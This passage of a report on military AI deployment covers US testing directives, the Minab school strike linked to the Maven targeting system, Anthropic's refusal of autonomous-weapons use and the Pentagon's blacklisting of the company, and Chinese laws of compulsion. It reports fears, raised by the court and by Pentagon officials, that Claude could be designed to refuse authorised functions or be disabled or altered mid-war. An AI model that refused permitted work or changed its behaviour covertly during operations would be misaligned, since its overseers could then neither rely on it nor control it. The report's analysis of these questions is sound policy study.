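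Later documents call for both speed and testing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires rigorous testing of AI systems, standard test methods within 120 days and plans for an AI test range. It gives the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons and orders yearly reviews after that. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the updated directive compressed testing.

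The deadline passed in early September, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* noted at the time. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published an update, so its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) was still the latest public version.

Other changes include both new safeguards and attempts to move faster. Since 8 September, AI-written code has needed the same or similar review and security testing as code written by people, and a human must approve AI-made changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. On 30 September Hegseth started a project to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare. The project will try out a buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026).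 Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes a further memo aimed at the long approval process for weapons that shoot down drones.

### AI and the school strike in Iran

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), relies on officials who described the findings anonymously. Several other outlets repeat what Bloomberg learned from such officials, so they do not independently confirm it.

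The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Satellite images taken over several years showed a dividing wall, a separate entrance and a playground. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an intelligence analyst reportedly noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not linked to the main targeting database. The database still listed the site as military.

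American planners were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images with other intelligence to help them find and rank targets. Asia Times cites an analyst who says Maven included Anthropic's Claude model. Preparing a target list had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, but Maven helped cut much of that work to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

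The officials said some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports both positions, and both could be true. If Maven was not designed to detect old intelligence, it could have worked as intended while staff wrongly relied on it to do so. That would still be unsafe deployment, because they would have been using the system for a task it had not been tested for.

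The officials also blamed the administration's demand for an overwhelming attack, which left less time to check targets, and cuts to the teams that protect civilians. No member of those teams had reviewed the site. If 1 per cent of the records for 1,000 targets were out of date, about ten strikes would hit places that had changed. Faster planning does not cause these errors, but it leaves people less time to catch them, for example by noticing a playground.

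This kind of mistake can happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, and the US government blamed outdated maps.

There is no public evidence that Palantir skipped a test or promised that Maven could detect old intelligence. After the strike, Palantir added tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target, and a source told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies. Such a check was evidently possible by then, but nobody has reported whether the Pentagon asked for one earlier or Palantir offered one.

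Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The commander of American forces in the region has also said that humans decide what to attack. Neither statement explains how long anyone spent checking this target. It is also unclear whether Claude processed the school's record, what tests Maven had passed, or how many of the other targets were wrong.

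The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would probably not have required more testing of Maven, because it generally does not cover decision support systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain that leads to an attack, including the software, as a weapon system. The updated directive could close this gap.

### Why more American failures are public

These cases became public through many different sources. Reuters obtained videos of the boats and an Air Force test summary, Breaking Defense obtained the Army memo, and an Army veteran posted the Ghost X crash on Instagram. Auditors interviewed the testing office's staff. Weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk at Minab after the administration had initially tried to blame Iran. Military specialists in China write about testing problems in general but rarely name a failed product.

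The longer list of American failures therefore doesn't show that American systems fail more often. Suppose each country had 20 serious failures, and each American failure had a 50% chance of becoming public, compared with 2% for each Chinese one. Outsiders would hear of about ten American failures, and there would be a two-in-three chance that they heard of no Chinese ones. A high-profile American company may also attract more attention than an obscure one with worse products.

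American and Chinese experts agreed in 2024 that governments should publish parts of their methods for testing military AI. The proposal is one of 22 non-binding practices in CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), the result of nearly two years of unofficial talks. The experts also recommended testing systems in conditions as close as possible to real operations and repeating the tests throughout a system's life.

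The United States has recently become less open about its weapons tests. By 31 July 2026, all of the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, according to the letter from members of Congress. Those reports described faults in major weapons whether or not anyone had leaked them. Without them, outsiders will depend more on leaks, which don't reliably show how often weapons fail.

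## Companies that refuse: Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the position of Chinese firms

In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons, partly because it thought such models were not reliable enough. This is the opposite of the haste critics expect from commercial suppliers. The Pentagon punished Anthropic and signed up other suppliers within months.

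### What Anthropic would not permit

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year military agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) uses both sides' emails and sworn statements to reconstruct what followed. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

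In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Hegseth's AI strategy required an "any lawful use" clause in the department's AI contracts.

Anthropic's chief executive publicly set out the company's position on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He defines fully autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without any human involvement. He accepts that they may one day be critical to national defence, but says today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He also says Anthropic offered to work with the department on improving reliability, but the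 department did not accept. His objection to mass surveillance was mainly about civil liberties, so it has little bearing on unsafe deployment.

Anthropic voluntarily told the Pentagon that Claude was unfit for a particular job. It explained in emails that it based its proposed limits on how the models behave and fail. But Amodei's public statement gives no error rates, so outsiders can't judge how far the models fell short or what test result would have changed his mind.

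The prohibition on autonomous warfare was only a contract term. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and could not alter a model or shut it down once the department had it. The ban also seems to have allowed decision support. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

### The department's case

Hegseth argued that the military must be able to use the models for every lawful purpose, and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. If so, the two sides disagreed about who should decide how the models are used, not about anything the Pentagon planned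 to do.

The department has a reasonable argument. Voters can remove a government that misuses its armed forces, but they can't remove a company's executives. Commanders also need to know that a tool will still be available halfway through an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a prohibition.

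Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the department and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned an operation in a conversation with another supplier. Before the ban, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in that operation.

However, a use can be lawful even if nobody has shown that the system is fit for it. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can also change its own testing rules for these weapons, so a supplier's refusal could matter most when the Pentagon is relaxing those rules.

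### The supply-chain designation

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, or possibly to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because Hegseth would be treating Anthropic as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it.

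More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though he gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even on civilian work. The formal designation was dated 3 March. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close here".

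American law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. In a memo supporting the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. In court, the government backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, but it still argued that it couldn't trust the company.

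The court record also gives rare detail about the buyer's checks. Before a new Claude model enters operational use, the department and outside cloud companies test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests, which makes them independent in a way that a supplier's own test report is not. The published part of the record does not include the results.

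### Two court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misapplied the law. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

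A federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse functions the department considered authorised. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but said the definition depended on its actions, not its motives. They did not dispute the conclusions of the San Francisco case.

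The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. By early December, the court did not appear to have decided whether to rehear the case.

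### What the other companies agreed to

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says they will provide AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use" and lists no limits. Warren complained that the department had not disclosed the contracts and that Reflection had not yet publicly released a model. She also asked how the department compares the accuracy of companies' models. The announcement gave only usage figures, such as the 1.3 million people who had tried GenAI.mil.

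Some of OpenAI's and Google's terms are public. OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, the day of Trump's order, and published extracts. Google signed its contract in April, and journalists obtained some of the wording.

| Company | Limit on autonomous weapons | How the company could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No lethal autonomous warfare | Contract only |
| OpenAI | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Contract, its own safety software, cloud-only access and cleared staff |
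| Google | "Should not be used for" such weapons without appropriate human oversight and control | No right to veto lawful government decisions |

OpenAI's limit depends on the government's own rules. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explains that the contract allows any use that law and Pentagon policy allow, whereas Anthropic wanted its prohibitions to apply regardless. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the contract will hold the department to today's rules even if they change. The published clause cites the 2023 version of the weapons directive when it requires rigorous testing. But the sentence about human control refers only to "Department policy", without a date, so outsiders can't be sure that a later change to that policy would have no effect.

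OpenAI has more practical control over its models than Anthropic had. It runs them in the cloud behind its own filters, and says this lets it check that the department respects the limits. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which the contract doesn't allow. That would prevent a drone that has lost its radio link from using the models, but a drone with a working link could in principle take instructions from a model in the cloud. The filters and OpenAI's staff would then have to catch the misuse.

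Google's wording is broader because it mentions target selection, according to The Next Web. But The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that legal experts think the safety clauses are unenforceable. Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Yet Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that both companies say they share Anthropic's red lines.

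Google had also turned down some military work. In February, after an internal ethics review, it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. It suffered no known punishment and still won the classified contract. Google left quietly, and the military wasn't yet relying on anything it had made for the contest. Refusing may be easier before a company becomes an important supplier.

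### Did the refusal slow deployment?

In September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael as saying on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The court record describes only two remaining restrictions, so Michael may have been referring to other terms or describing these two loosely.

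There is no public evidence that Anthropic's refusal stopped or delayed a particular weapon. The refusal may have encouraged OpenAI to publish its contract terms, and it made the reliability of AI weapons a public issue. But the military could buy similar models elsewhere, so all Anthropic could do alone was withhold its own.

A refusal is much more effective if every capable supplier also refuses. If four companies could do a job and each had an independent 50 per cent chance of refusing, all four would refuse only one time in 16. But real companies influence one another. More than 580 Google employees asked their chief executive to reject classified work, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. The designation, however, could frighten other suppliers into agreeing.

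The refusal may also have created a safety risk. Moving classified work to new models means repeating the tests for every important task, and the deadline of about six months came from a political order, not from test results. Nobody has reported a failure caused by the switch, but a buyer that replaces a cautious supplier in a hurry could end up with a less thoroughly tested system.

Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon's business because it had many civilian customers. It told the court that cancelled contracts might cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but in November it listed its shares at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A reputation for caution may even help it sell to civilian customers. A small firm that depends on military contracts, whether in the United States or China, would find it much harder to refuse.

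### What Chinese law requires

Three Chinese laws often come up in arguments about whether a company could refuse the PLA. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand "necessary" help. Anyone who obstructs their lawful work can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. The law covers military intelligence agencies, so the PLA cyber intelligence unit whose associates visited Zhipu could presumably invoke it.

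The law covers intelligence work, however, and has no provision requiring a company to bid to supply a targeting program or a robot dog. But its vagueness makes it more threatening, because a company can't be sure what counts as intelligence work and has little hope that a court would limit a government demand.

China's National Defence Law, revised in 2020, requires companies that take on defence research or accept military purchases to supply products that meet quality standards. A company that knowingly delivered untested software would have trouble meeting that duty. The law also allows the state to requisition property for defence mobilisation and provides for compensation.

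The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 gives the state its clearest powers of compulsion. After ordering a mobilisation, the state can requisition civilian equipment, premises and other resources that its reserves can't provide, and every organisation must comply. The state can also call up most adults of working age for defence duties. In a war over Taiwan, for example, the government could probably take over an AI company's data centre and order its engineers to keep it running.

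None of the three laws clearly obliges an AI company to accept an ordinary military contract in peacetime. The United States can also compel companies, as Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act shows. But Anthropic was able to challenge the government in two courts and win in one, an option Chinese suppliers do not seem to have.

### Informal pressure and willing sale

Chinese officials can put pressure on a company without invoking any of these laws, because they control licences, permission to sell shares and much of the finance. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, days after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulation. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. Neither decision concerned military work, and regulators had other reasons to act. Even so, an executive who remembered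 them would hesitate before publishing a statement like Amodei's.

The PLA may seldom need to apply such pressure, because most of the bidders for its AI contracts probably want the money. With thousands of bidders, it also has little reason to force an unwilling firm to work for it, since it could turn to another, as the Pentagon did. A contract notice wouldn't show, however, whether an official had pressured the winner.

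Like Unitree, several of China's best-known technology companies have denied working for the military:

- DJI, the world's largest maker of civilian drones, says it does not make or sell products for military use. In April 2022 it suspended business in Russia and Ukraine to help keep its drones out of combat.
- Baidu denied any partnership with a PLA university in January 2024, after a newspaper reported that researchers there had tested a military AI system on its Ernie chatbot.
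- Alibaba rejected as false a White House memo, reported by the Financial Times in November 2025, which alleged that it had helped the PLA to target the United States.

DJI's suspension is the clearest documented refusal, but it concerned foreign armies, and both sides in Ukraine kept getting its drones through other sellers. There appears to be no public case of a Chinese AI company refusing a request from the PLA, but that is weak evidence that it never happens. A company could decline by not bidding or by saying it was too busy, and it would have good reason to keep the decision quiet, as Google did when it left its contest.

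A public refusal on Anthropic's scale is much less likely in China. Large companies such as Alibaba and Baidu have enough civilian income to do without military sales, but the state can threaten that income. Small integrators have less to fear from publicity but need the contracts more. Neither kind of company is likely to reliably slow the PLA if it decides to rush deployment.

### The American list of Chinese military companies

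In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies. Alibaba says it is not a military company and takes no part in military-civil fusion, and Baidu has called the allegation baseless. The listing limits the Pentagon's purchases from these companies but does not ban them from selling to ordinary Americans.

The law behind the list is broad. A company can qualify if the PLA owns or controls it, or if it contributes to China's defence industry through military-civil fusion, which can include receiving certain kinds of state support. The Pentagon doesn't have to show that the company sold weapons or willingly helped the PLA.

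DJI's case shows that a company's own policy may count for little. The Pentagon listed DJI in 2022, and the company sued two years later. In September 2025 a federal judge rejected several of the Pentagon's arguments, including the claim that the Communist Party owned or controlled DJI. He still upheld the listing, partly because DJI's technology had substantial military uses, regardless of the company's rules for customers.

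Companies are listed for alleged links with the military, whether or not their products are safe. BYD's listing is not evidence about how often its driver assistance misses a stationary lorry, and an unlisted company may sell the PLA dangerous software. Anthropic's designation is not evidence about product safety either, because the department based it on distrust of the company and not on poor test results.

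### When anyone can download the model

A company can refuse to sell a model only if it controls who gets it, and the maker of an open-weight model does not. Even if DeepSeek's directors published a statement as firm as Amodei's, the PLA could keep running the models it already has.

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company said the researchers had no permission, but it had no practical way to stop them. Days later, Meta announced that it would let American defence agencies use Llama.
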